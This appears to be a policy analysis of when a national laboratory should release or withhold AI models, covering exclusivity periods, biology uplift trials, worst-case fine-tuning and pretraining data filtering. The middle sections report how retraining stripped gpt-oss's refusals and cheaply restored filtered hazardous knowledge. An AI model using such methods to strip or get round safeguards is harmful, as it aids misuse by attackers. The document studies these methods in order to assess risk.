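In 2023 two US senators faulted Meta for releasing the first LLaMA model with too little thought about abuse. Supporters of open models make the opposite complaint about American companies generally; McQuade of Arcee AI said the country had dropped the ball. Zuckerberg's later reasons may be sincere, but Meta was also spending far more on AI by then, so it had more to lose by giving the result away. Outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

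### What an algorithm is worth

Companies have more reason to guard their methods if those methods drive progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, can see data that outsiders can't, and he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan's data include three older Claude models that were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index, so the improvement came from what the company did afterwards.

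noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and that every gain came from later training. A developer that already has a good base model may therefore need only a better training method to catch up.

Ho and colleagues estimated the value of better methods from outside the companies. They relate a model's capability C to F, the number of operations used to train it:

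C = k × ln F + b.

Here k is how much capability grows with computation, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in scale. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

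At that rate, a developer whose methods are six months ahead can match a rival that uses about 2.4 times as much computation. This advantage is worth more money as training gets more expensive, which is one reason an algorithm may now be worth more than it was in 2019.

The best models gained about 0.55 a year on this scale. Better methods alone would have given about 0.3, a little over half of the progress. But that 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, and the sixfold figure anywhere from 1 to 50, mainly because the three Llama families give quite different values of k. Kaplan's claim fits within the upper part of that range. Ho and colleagues also had to use public figures for training computation. Anthropic says outsiders have overestimated how much computation it uses for training, and if that is true mainly of recent models, the method would understate how fast algorithms have improved.

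In this study, "algorithm" includes the training data as well as the method, so some of the sixfold gain comes from better data. A lab can't conclude that a new method without the right data is worth six times as much computing power.

Companies treat such knowledge as valuable. When the evaluator METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep back anything "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even the amount of computation used in training is usually secret. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage in disclosing it.

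### Why an algorithm is hard to keep

The ideas behind a project may be its most valuable part and also the hardest to protect. A security team can watch for the transfer of a large model's weights because the file is so big. But an idea may take only two sentences to explain, and researchers who change employers can't help taking it with them.

Outsiders can often reproduce a capability without being told how it works. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI didn't publish the training method and hid most of the reasoning from users, but it announced that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had produced the improvement and that more of it gave better results. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight model with comparable scores in mathematics and programming,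 along with a paper on how it had trained the model. GCHQ, which announced nothing, had public-key cryptography to itself for several years. The comparison is crude, since far more people were working on language models in 2024 than on cryptography in 1973, but it suggests that announcing a success reveals much of what others need to reproduce it.

Model weights can leak even when the files are large. Meta gave the first LLaMA weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them publicly. The leak had more to do with how many copies Meta had handed out than with how the weights were stored. A lab that shares weights with dozens of partners should expect the capability to stay exclusive for less time than if it kept a single copy on an isolated machine.

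A leaked idea doesn't help everyone equally. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little for small models and much more for large ones, so a small group may gain almost nothing from an idea that helps a state with large computers a lot. Finding ideas also takes computing power, because researchers have to test them. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that researchers and computers each limit how useful the other is. Someone who learns which idea worked can skip the experiments on those that didn't, which helps most when a rival has good researchers but too few processors to test all their ideas.

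### What carries over to a national laboratory

The measured lags apply most directly to general methods and general language models. Thousands of people elsewhere are working on the same problems with the same public data, so a lab that withholds a method or model of this kind will probably have exclusive use of it only for months. Under the invented values used earlier, exclusivity had to last a year and a half for withholding to be worthwhile, so the lab should release it.

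A capability that depends on rare data can stay exclusive for longer, because a rival can't produce the data through ingenuity alone. The National Ignition Facility took about 12 years to build, from 1997 to 2009, and a country without such a laser has to build one, get access to another country's or steal the results. Data from nuclear tests are even harder to replace, because a country repeating the measurements now would have to break a widely observed moratorium, and other countries would detect the tests. A model trained on those test data could stay exclusive for decades.

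| What the lab withholds | How others would get an equivalent | Probable exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| A general training method | Their own research, departing staff, or hints in an announcement | Months, perhaps longer if the lab says nothing |
| A general language model | Training a similar one on public data | Roughly 4 to 10 months |
| Runs from an ordinary simulation code | Running an open code, or writing one | Months to a few years |
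| Results from a unique facility | Building a similar facility, or theft | Often a decade or more, unless they leak |
| Data from nuclear tests | Theft, or new tests | Possibly decades |

Only the first two rows rest on measurements of recent AI systems, and the first row uses very few cases. The third draws partly on OpenMC, which took under two years to develop. The last two rows are inferences from how hard the data are to reproduce, and espionage could make them badly wrong. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had helped by passing on the design, although few secrets have ever had stronger protection.

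The metal surrogate could belong in several of these rows, depending on the metal. For steel, engineers can find published measurements and run an open impact code, so another group might train a comparable model within a year or so of deciding to. The plutonium version depends on data that only a few governments have. Both versions could use the same training code, and the lab would gain very little by keeping it secret, because somebody else will work out a similar method long before they get the plutonium data.

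AI may shorten some of these periods. Agents can train surrogates, as URSA did, and they can also write simulation code. Their ability to write code threatens exclusivity in the third row more than in the last two, because code can't replace a measurement that nobody has made. A surrogate that predicts well from sparse data would somewhat reduce the need for such measurements.

Instead of relying on figures from another field, a lab could record when each of its tools first worked and when an outsider first published an equivalent. After a few years it would have its own lags for shock physics or fusion design. It would have to define "equivalent" beforehand, since that choice alone moved Epoch AI's estimate from four months to six. The record would miss rivals that catch up without publishing, so for the most sensitive tools the lab would still need an estimate from the intelligence agencies.

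## Experiments that measure the risk a release adds

Even if a rival will match a capability within a year, a lab needs to know how much harm an earlier release could do. Researchers usually try to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do with the web and existing models. In the decision rule, marginal risk determines how much delaying misuse adds to g (the yearly gain from withholding). Nearly all the public experiments concern biology, where AI developers fear that chatbots could help untrained people make weapons.

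### A comparison with what people already have

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* uses the word "uplift" for a change in what people can do because they have AI. How large the uplift looks depends on what the comparison group has. Suppose 100 untrained people attempt a difficult technical task with each of three sets of tools, with these invented results:

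| Tools | People who succeed |
|---|---|
| The web | 10 |
| The web and existing models | 14 |
| The web, existing models and the new model | 15 |

The success rate is 15% with the new model, 14% with models that are already public, and 10% with the web alone. Releasing the new model therefore adds only one percentage point. A tester who compared it with the web alone would report an increase of five points, but four of those come from the models that are already public.

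A one-point increase in the success rate may be acceptable for a single release. But if ten developers each release a model that adds one point, the rate rises by ten points, even though no single release looked dangerous. Ovadya and Whittlestone described this kind of gradual increase in risk.

Small differences are also very hard to measure, because detecting them takes far more participants than real trials have had. By the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), a trial needs about 680 people in each group to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 15%, and more than 19,000 to distinguish 14% from 15%.

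### Trials with people

In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a test of whether AI helps people with real laboratory work. OpenAI said that writing out the steps of a procedure is much easier than carrying them out correctly on real samples. The partners planned to use GPT-4o, which could take spoken questions and camera images. But in early sessions, volunteers found the voice and video distracting, and they often got instructions from the model to press red buttons that the equipment didn't have. The lab switched to text and a different model, o1.

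*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, December 2025) reports an experiment in which ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had the AI model o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 and one without it finished. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without it, and chemical analysis confirmed the product for three people with o1 and two without it.

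If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone. Five months earlier, in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), Los Alamos had said the findings showed ways AI can raise novices' skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues say only that their results are consistent with this.

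OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the paper appeared, so the results already described an old model. Romero-Severson and colleagues think such trials take too long to repeat for every release. They recommend running a few large trials, finding the exact points where AI helps, and building automated tests around those points.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Of these, 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of the safety filters switched off, and the other 76 had only the web. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared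 with five without it (6.6%).

The AI group did better on some parts of the work. For example, 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and they generally got further through each procedure. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have somewhat reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

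Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls the result a "snapshot" to compare with later trials.

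AI helped novices far more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested two groups, of 10 and 47 people, on eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the web. On three of the four tests with expert scores, they also beat experts who had worked without AI. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people who learn to use them well could gain even more.

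Both studies used models from about the same period, so the type of task probably explains much of the difference. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching. The user of the metal surrogate only has to run a program and interpret the answer, so a trial of manual skills could easily understate what such a model adds.

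The participants also differ from the people a weapons lab worries about most. A foreign weapons programme employs trained scientists, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, notes that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The lab would want to know how many years a release saves such a programme, which an eight-week trial of novices can't measure.

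These trials also did not test specialised scientific models. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a comment in which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said it knew of no published evaluation of how much biological design models could add to weapons development.

To measure marginal risk directly, a trial has to compare a new model with an existing one. Reflection AI, which has agreed to provide DOE with open models, did this before releasing its first open-weight model, Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and nobody did any laboratory work. The average scores were 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but the median was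 zero in both groups. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection AI acknowledged the difference wasn't statistically significant, but also concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The trial can't support that conclusion because no group worked without AI. The person who scored 56 may matter more than the median, since one successful attacker could do enormous harm. A trial with ten people per group is unlikely to include someone like that, and can't show how common such people are.

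### Worst-case tests before a release

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it, so the released version's behaviour is a poor guide to what a determined user could make it do. OpenAI therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it in August 2025. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first was whether an attacker could raise the model to "High" capability, a threshold that in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

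In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has skilled staff and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but can't train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They retrained gpt-oss separately for biology and for hacking. Further training removed nearly all of the model's refusals of dangerous requests and left its abilities intact. A lab therefore shouldn't count on refusals as lasting protection once the weights are public.

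The retrained model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused requests. On OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High, on one and worse on the others. It was generally the strongest open model, but by small margins. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Retraining hardly improved its hacking, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI judged the marginal risk small and released the weights.

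That judgement could be wrong in either direction. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the competing models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so a better team might have made the model more capable. A worst-case test can prove that a danger exists, but how much it means when the test finds none depends on the testers' skill and effort.

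The worst-case risk from a release can also grow over time. The developer can't recall the weights, and someone could apply future training methods to them, much as Z.ai did when it turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3.

Wallace and colleagues warn developers to consider absolute risk as well, because many small increases can add up to a dangerous level. Reflection AI's results from November 2026 show how much added risk and absolute risk can differ. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert. GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, scored 60.7%. Beam therefore added almost nothing on this test, but all 13 open models in the comparison beat the median expert.

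A weapons lab could probably run a better worst-case test in its own field than a company could, because its staff know which predictions would help a weapons designer. Before releasing the steel version of the metal surrogate, the lab could ask cleared physicists to adapt the model to a restricted metal while a second team attempted the same problem with public codes. The lab could use the time the first team saved to estimate the marginal risk of a skilled rival using the model, though only for the uses the physicists thought to try.

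### Removing hazardous data before training

Since users can train away a model's refusals, some developers try to stop the model from learning hazardous material at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. A program searched the training text for keywords linked to biological threats. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. In another version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

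The filtered models performed much worse on the hazardous topics and as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The filtering also withstood retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had. However, the models could still use hazardous information supplied with the question, so filtering gives little protection when a user can look the information up.

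The amount of filtering seems to matter. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering withstands retraining better than removing knowledge after training does, and that this advantage grows with the size of the model.

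Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could undo the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100, despite its resistance to 300 million tokens of training. They also tested filtering on models that learn patterns in protein sequences, which are closer to what a national lab might build than a chatbot is. They trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

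Filtering worked better as the models grew. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, greater size improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on the removed data, which restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing for the largest model.

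As a safeguard, the developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model of DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, according to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*. Eukaryotes include animals and plants. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained Evo 2 on excluded genomes and improved some of the abilities that the developers had tried to limit. Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without filtering, so the study can't show how much of the lost ability retraining restored. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that retraining could restore excluded knowledge quickly in some cases. GovAI concludes that filtering slows or deters misuse but doesn't block it.

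Newer methods may make removed knowledge more expensive to restore. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) suppressed a subject during training as well as filtering it out, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. In a model with a billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took over 20 times as much data as after filtering alone. But if the original attack costs $100, a 20-fold increase brings it to only $2,000, which wouldn't stop a government or a well-funded group.

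These costs apply only if the attacker can get the missing data. Many virus sequences are public, but measurements of plutonium under weapon conditions are not. If a lab trains the metal surrogate without plutonium data, a newer weapons programme can't simply add the data back. Leaving data out may therefore protect a national lab's models much better than it protects models built on public biology. The lab would still have to check whether a model trained on other metals needs unusually few plutonium measurements to predict well.

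Filtering also protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. A lab might remove the plutonium runs but overlook steel runs at pressures chosen to match a warhead. The filter hinders legitimate users too, since a vaccine researcher may need data on the viruses that the developers left out.

### Tests that outsiders can't check

Publishing a risk test can give away hazardous information. Reflection AI left several key steps out of its scoring guide for this reason, and Active Site asked an advisory board to consider the risks before publishing. Readers can still see how many people took part in these trials and how they scored, but can't fully judge whether Reflection AI's scoring measured the right things.

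Results from tests of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge would be harder to publish. If a lab asks a model questions about weapon design, the correct answers may be Restricted Data, and the score could reveal which problems the model solves. The lab might be able to announce only that the model passed. Outsiders would then have to trust an organisation that may have its own reasons to release the model or keep it.

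Another weapons lab could provide some independent checking. Los Alamos and Livermore, for example, both have cleared weapon designers who could repeat the other lab's test. A lab could also publish its method with a harmless task in place of the sensitive one, as Los Alamos did with proinsulin. Outside researchers could then look for flaws in the method without seeing the classified result.

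## Criteria for deciding when a capability should be restricted

A risk test can estimate how much danger a release adds, but a lab still has to decide how much to accept. Expert bodies and researchers have proposed criteria for this decision since the Cold War. Most wrote for universities, companies or the whole government, so a national lab can't simply adopt their criteria.

### The Corson panel's four conditions

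In the early 1980s, US officials feared that the Soviet Union was building up its forces with the help of American research. A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined the problem in the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). It recommended leaving all university research unrestricted unless the technology met every one of four conditions:

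- The field is moving fast, and discoveries soon find applications.
- The technology has a clear and direct military use, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production methods.
- Obtaining it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
- Nobody else could supply it, except friendly countries whose controls are just as secure.

A subject stays open if it fails any one of the conditions. Research on monoclonal antibodies was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics mattered to air forces, but it was a mature field in which new results would give the Soviets little immediate help. Microelectronics was the panel's main example of a field that might meet all four conditions.

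The panel wanted narrow controls partly because nobody could show it a documented case in which open scientific communication had directly led to a significant loss of critical technology. The Soviets gained more from legal equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade. The panel worried more about know-how, which a visitor could pick up by working in a laboratory for months. It also expected the United States to stay ahead by inventing faster than its rivals could copy, a strategy it called "security by accomplishment".

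A few projects might meet all four conditions without being sensitive enough to classify. In these cases, the National Academies panel would let the government exclude citizens of certain countries from the work and take 60 days to review a manuscript and request changes. The government could not order those changes. The panel also wanted the government to keep a regular count of such restrictions. The official list of militarily critical technologies was about 700 pages long, and the panel thought it useless as a guide to what scientists could discuss.

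Restricting one more tool disrupts a weapons lab less than it would the universities the panel was protecting, because the lab already has cleared staff and secure buildings. The lab may also be more concerned about newer weapons programmes than the Soviet one. Soviet weapon designers had little to gain from mature science because they already knew most of it, but a newer programme could gain a great deal. The panel said that it hadn't studied transfers to what it called Third World countries, and that this problem might in time overshadow the Soviet one.

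### Early criteria for machine learning

*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) was an early attempt to write criteria for this field. Forbidden knowledge is knowledge that people consider too dangerous or sensitive to produce or share. Hagendorff proposes assessing it by the size of the possible harm, how soon the harm could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse.

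These are sensible questions, but a lab can't add up the scores, because a high score for harm makes a tool more worrying while a high score for required skill makes it less so. The list also has no cut-off and leaves out the benefits of publishing.

Hagendorff's scale of availability is more practical. It runs from an idea through a concept paper, pseudocode (an outline of a program that a computer can't run), a detailed paper, training data, trained models and source code to a finished product. The developers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, stopped at pseudocode to avoid harming online poker. Hagendorff places source code above trained models, which is debatable for scientific models. Someone with a surrogate's weights has most of the capability, while someone with only the training code still needs the data.

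Machine learning researchers also seem more willing to hold back models than methods. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Of those asked about each item, 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. A majority (59%) agreed that institutions should review work before publication if it has some chance of causing harm.

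That majority is weaker support for restriction than it sounds. The survey described review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing, so a researcher could favour it and still object to a veto. Only 17% of the people invited took part, and they answered in autumn 2019, when GPT-2 was the main controversy. Respondents also might not want a weapons lab to do the reviewing. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States gave the US military an average trust score of 0.73, while the general public gave it 1.56.

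### Thresholds for open models

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict the ones then available. The agency thought the evidence was too weak either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It proposed a continuing programme to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act if a model crossed one (NTIA, 2024).

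For each risk, officials would choose an indicator, a threshold and possible responses in advance. They would also track what NTIA calls the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open model matching it. This is close to T (the exclusivity period) in the decision rule, but from the government's point of view. Once an open model has the capability, a restriction may have little effect.

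NTIA illustrated the method with a model that helps someone inside the country make a weapon. The two indicators are the education the person would need and how hard the materials are to buy. Officials would consider restricting models if an average adult could succeed, even if the law tightly controlled the materials. They would do nothing if the person needed both a specialised doctorate and tightly controlled materials.

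Doing nothing in that last case could be a serious mistake for a weapons lab. A foreign weapons programme employs people with doctorates and has a government to obtain plutonium for them. NTIA acknowledged that its example didn't cover scientifically sophisticated groups and that specialists should write the real thresholds. DOE would need a different indicator, perhaps the number of months a model saves an experienced designer.

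NTIA also warned against judging models mainly by size. A 2023 executive order had defined the models of concern partly as those with tens of billions of parameters. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 then outperformed the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks. NTIA listed ten factors to consider, including how confidential the training data are and how hard they would be to reproduce. Those two are probably the most useful for a national lab, whose most sensitive models may be quite small.

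The government has since followed the advice against restriction more clearly than the advice about thresholds. The Commerce Department exempted published weights from its short-lived rule of January 2025. FedScoop reports that DOE now promotes open weights, hoping they will bring scientists and AI developers together around shared infrastructure. Commerce did restrict two models in June 2026, but both were closed, and its order doesn't seem to have relied on a threshold published in advance.

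NTIA cited early frameworks in which OpenAI and Anthropic set thresholds for themselves. A threshold like OpenAI's "High" level in biology is better than a parameter count because it describes what people could do with the model. But a lab that set its own threshold would face the same conflict of interest as a company, because it would be deciding whether a model it wants to release has reached that threshold.

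Restrictions can apply to data as well as models. NTIA mentions limiting access to datasets on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A tiered scheme for biology could leave nearly all data open and require identity checks or a secure computer for the rest, such as measurements of which mutations help a virus spread. Like filtering, this would work only for data that people can't easily get elsewhere.

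### Advice written for DOE

The National Academies' *Foundation Models for Scientific Discovery and Innovation* (2025) covers DOE's own models. Its committee calls the dual-use problem "acute" when a lab trains a model on sensitive nuclear, power-grid or materials data and then shares it without safeguards. The committee recommends clear DOE policies on access and licensing, along with model cards, which are short documents describing a model's purpose and restrictions. It also recommends filters, usage logs, limits on the number of requests, and approval for sensitive features.

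Most of these technical safeguards work only on a hosted service. For the most sensitive models, then, the advice amounts to keeping the weights.

The committee complains that labs often can't properly check a model because companies keep its weights and data closed. It wants labs to publish training records and reproducibility tests where feasible. If the material is too sensitive to publish, approved staff could repeat the work in a controlled setting. The National Academies also recommend large data facilities for both classified and unclassified work. The committee doesn't specify how sensitive data must be before openness stops being feasible.

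### One invented model in five parts

Suppose a lab builds a surrogate for radiation hydrodynamics, the study of how very hot matter flows while it emits and absorbs radiation. Astronomers use this physics to model exploding stars, and fusion researchers use it to design fuel capsules. It also matters in thermonuclear weapons. The lab trains one version on published problems in astronomy and a second on controlled simulations from its own code. It then compares both versions with that code to find where they are wrong.

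| Part | Decision | What could change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Release | A feature that is useful only under weapon conditions |
| Training code | Release without the settings for the controlled runs | Evidence that the code alone would save a rival much time |
| Weights trained on public data | Release after a misuse test by experts | A finding that a few extra simulations would adapt the model to weapon conditions |
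| Weights trained on controlled simulations | Keep, with access for approved partners | An equivalent public model, or an official decision to lift the controls on the simulations |
| Error analysis | Publish results for public problems, but not detailed comparisons with the controlled code | A way to summarise the comparisons without revealing the code's answers |

Releasing the architecture is an easy decision because many groups develop neural networks for fluid flow, and somebody would probably publish a similar design within months. Releasing the training code is nearly as easy, but its default settings might list the temperatures and densities that the controlled simulations covered. The lab should replace those with settings for the public problems.

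Outsiders could train the public-data weights themselves, so releasing them adds little risk unless the training was very expensive. The lab should still ask cleared physicists to try adapting the weights to a restricted case. The second set of weights carries information from the controlled simulations, so existing rules would normally prevent open release. Even a hosted version should be limited to approved users, because users could distill the model by training a copy on its outputs.

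The error analysis looks like harmless documentation, but it can reveal more than the code does. For a given set of conditions x, let p(x) be the public model's prediction and s(x) the answer from the controlled simulation. The error is

e(x) = p(x) − s(x).

Anyone can run the public weights to calculate the model's prediction, p(x). If the lab also publishes the model's error, e(x), a reader can recover the controlled code's answer, s(x) = p(x) − e(x). For example, if the model predicts a temperature of 112 units and the lab lists an error of +12, the controlled code's answer is 100. With enough published errors, the reader could correct the public model across much of the range.

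An average error over thousands of cases reveals far less than detailed errors do. But a fusion researcher can't tell from an average which predictions to distrust, so withholding the details makes the released model less useful and perhaps less safe. The lab could publish detailed errors for the public problems and warn people not to use the model outside the range those problems cover.

### Where the criteria conflict

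The criteria conflict most over model weights trained on controlled simulations. The 2025 committee would treat these weights as an acute problem, but a lab that read the Corson conditions literally might leave them unrestricted. Radiation hydrodynamics is a mature field, and Russia and China presumably have their own codes, so the United States isn't the only source.

The result changes if "technology" means machine learning surrogates, which are developing quickly, rather than the underlying physics. It also depends on the rival, because a Chinese code is of no use to a country that China won't share it with. The lab should therefore ask whether this particular rival has another source. The Corson panel treated classified work separately and recognised that the Atomic Energy Act had its own rules for weapons information, so it is unlikely to have intended its conditions to allow the release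 of weapons data.

Opinions on the training code are also divided. Hagendorff's scale places source code just below a finished product, which suggests caution. The Corson panel thought that a manufacturing "recipe" could be more sensitive than the science behind it, and training code is a sort of recipe. NTIA concentrated on weights. For this model, the code seems safe to release because the scarce input is the data.

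The error analysis is worrying for the opposite reason, since nearly all the advice favours publishing it. NTIA wants developers to publish test results as far as possible, and the 2025 committee wants good documentation. The 1982 National Academies panel wanted the critical technologies list to leave out components that weren't sensitive in themselves. Hagendorff's scale has no step for evaluation results. A reviewer who applied any of these criteria to the error table alone could easily miss the subtraction problem.

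Much of the disagreement comes from unstated assumptions about who would misuse the tool. The Corson panel had a superpower in mind, Hagendorff wrote mostly about fraud, propaganda and surveillance, and NTIA's example is a domestic attacker. A lab should write down who it is worried about before choosing criteria.

### Why the point of change is hard to see

Even a lab with good criteria may not notice when a tool begins to meet them. Suppose the first public version of the radiation surrogate has a typical error of 40%, each new version cuts the error by a quarter, and the model becomes useful to a weapons designer when its error falls below 10%.

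| Version | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 22.5% |
| 4 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 12.7% |
| 6 | 9.5% |

Version 6 is the dangerous one, but it improves on version 5 no more than version 5 improved on version 4. A reviewer who compares each version with the previous one will see five routine updates. Hagendorff similarly distinguishes a single invention that creates a danger from many small ones that gradually add up to it, as happened with fake video.

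A tool can also become more sensitive even if the lab hasn't changed it. Somebody may connect the surrogate to an AI agent that designs experiments, or discover that it works on a problem its developers never tried. NTIA includes such unplanned abilities among its ten factors. The Corson panel expected basic research to have applications 10 or 20 years later, often in unexpected ways, and considered this a reason not to restrict such research. Controls broad enough to catch every future use would have covered huge areas of science.

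The error table is also an example of the composition problem, because it is sensitive only when combined with the public weights. One office might approve the weights in March and another might approve the table in September, and each could be right about the file it reviewed.

A lab often learns how important a tool is only after people adopt it. The Metropolis algorithm took years to spread beyond physics. The National Academies panel attributed America's later lead in electronics to the free spread of information about transistors in the early 1950s. A reviewer at the time could hardly have measured that benefit, and would have found the military uses much easier to imagine. By the time there is good evidence of a tool's importance, thousands of people may depend on it, which makes restricting it more disruptive.

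Reviewers have their own reasons to be cautious. Suppose a reviewer handles 100 tools a year and one of them would cause serious harm. A reviewer who refuses all 100 prevents the harm but also blocks 99 harmless tools. Few people will complain, because most people who would have used the tools never hear of them. If the reviewer approves the harmful one, there may be an investigation. The wartime patent officials who preferred to "play it safe" were responding to much the same incentives.

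Developers may be biased toward release. Hagendorff warns that scientists may play down risks in order to publish. This doesn't reliably cancel out a reviewer's bias toward refusal, because the developers describe the tool and the reviewer makes the decision. Developers who expect a refusal have more reason to leave out awkward details, and reviewers who suspect such omissions have more reason to refuse. The Corson panel's proposal to count restrictions would help a little by showing managers how often reviewers refuse.

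These mistakes matter more because a lab can't undo a release. If it withholds version 6 of the surrogate, everyone still has version 5, and outsiders may be able to make the next improvement themselves. The lab therefore has to recognise the danger early, when it has the least evidence.

### Three ways to catch the change

A lab could repeat its release review for every major version of a tool. The National Academies committee recommends a similar practice for AI that controls fusion experiments or power grids, with new tests whenever the data, the model or the conditions of use change. The committee was concerned with reliability, but the same changes are good reasons to repeat a release review. A new review would catch a switch from public data to controlled simulations, for example.

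Reviewers who assess each new version would probably miss the gradual improvement in the table unless they compared every version with a fixed baseline, such as the first release or the best public alternative. They would also miss changes outside the lab, because a new use for an existing version doesn't trigger a review. Developers could avoid review by calling a large change minor. A list of changes that always count as major, starting with new training data, would make this harder.

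A laboratory could also release tools by default and name in advance the events that would stop a release, an approach that resembles the Corson conditions and NTIA's thresholds. For the radiation surrogate, these events might be the use of any controlled data, an error below a set level, or a test in which cleared physicists finish a restricted task much faster with the model than with public codes. The reviewer would then have a definite reason to refuse a tool that triggered one of them and, just as important, some protection after approving a tool that triggered none of them.

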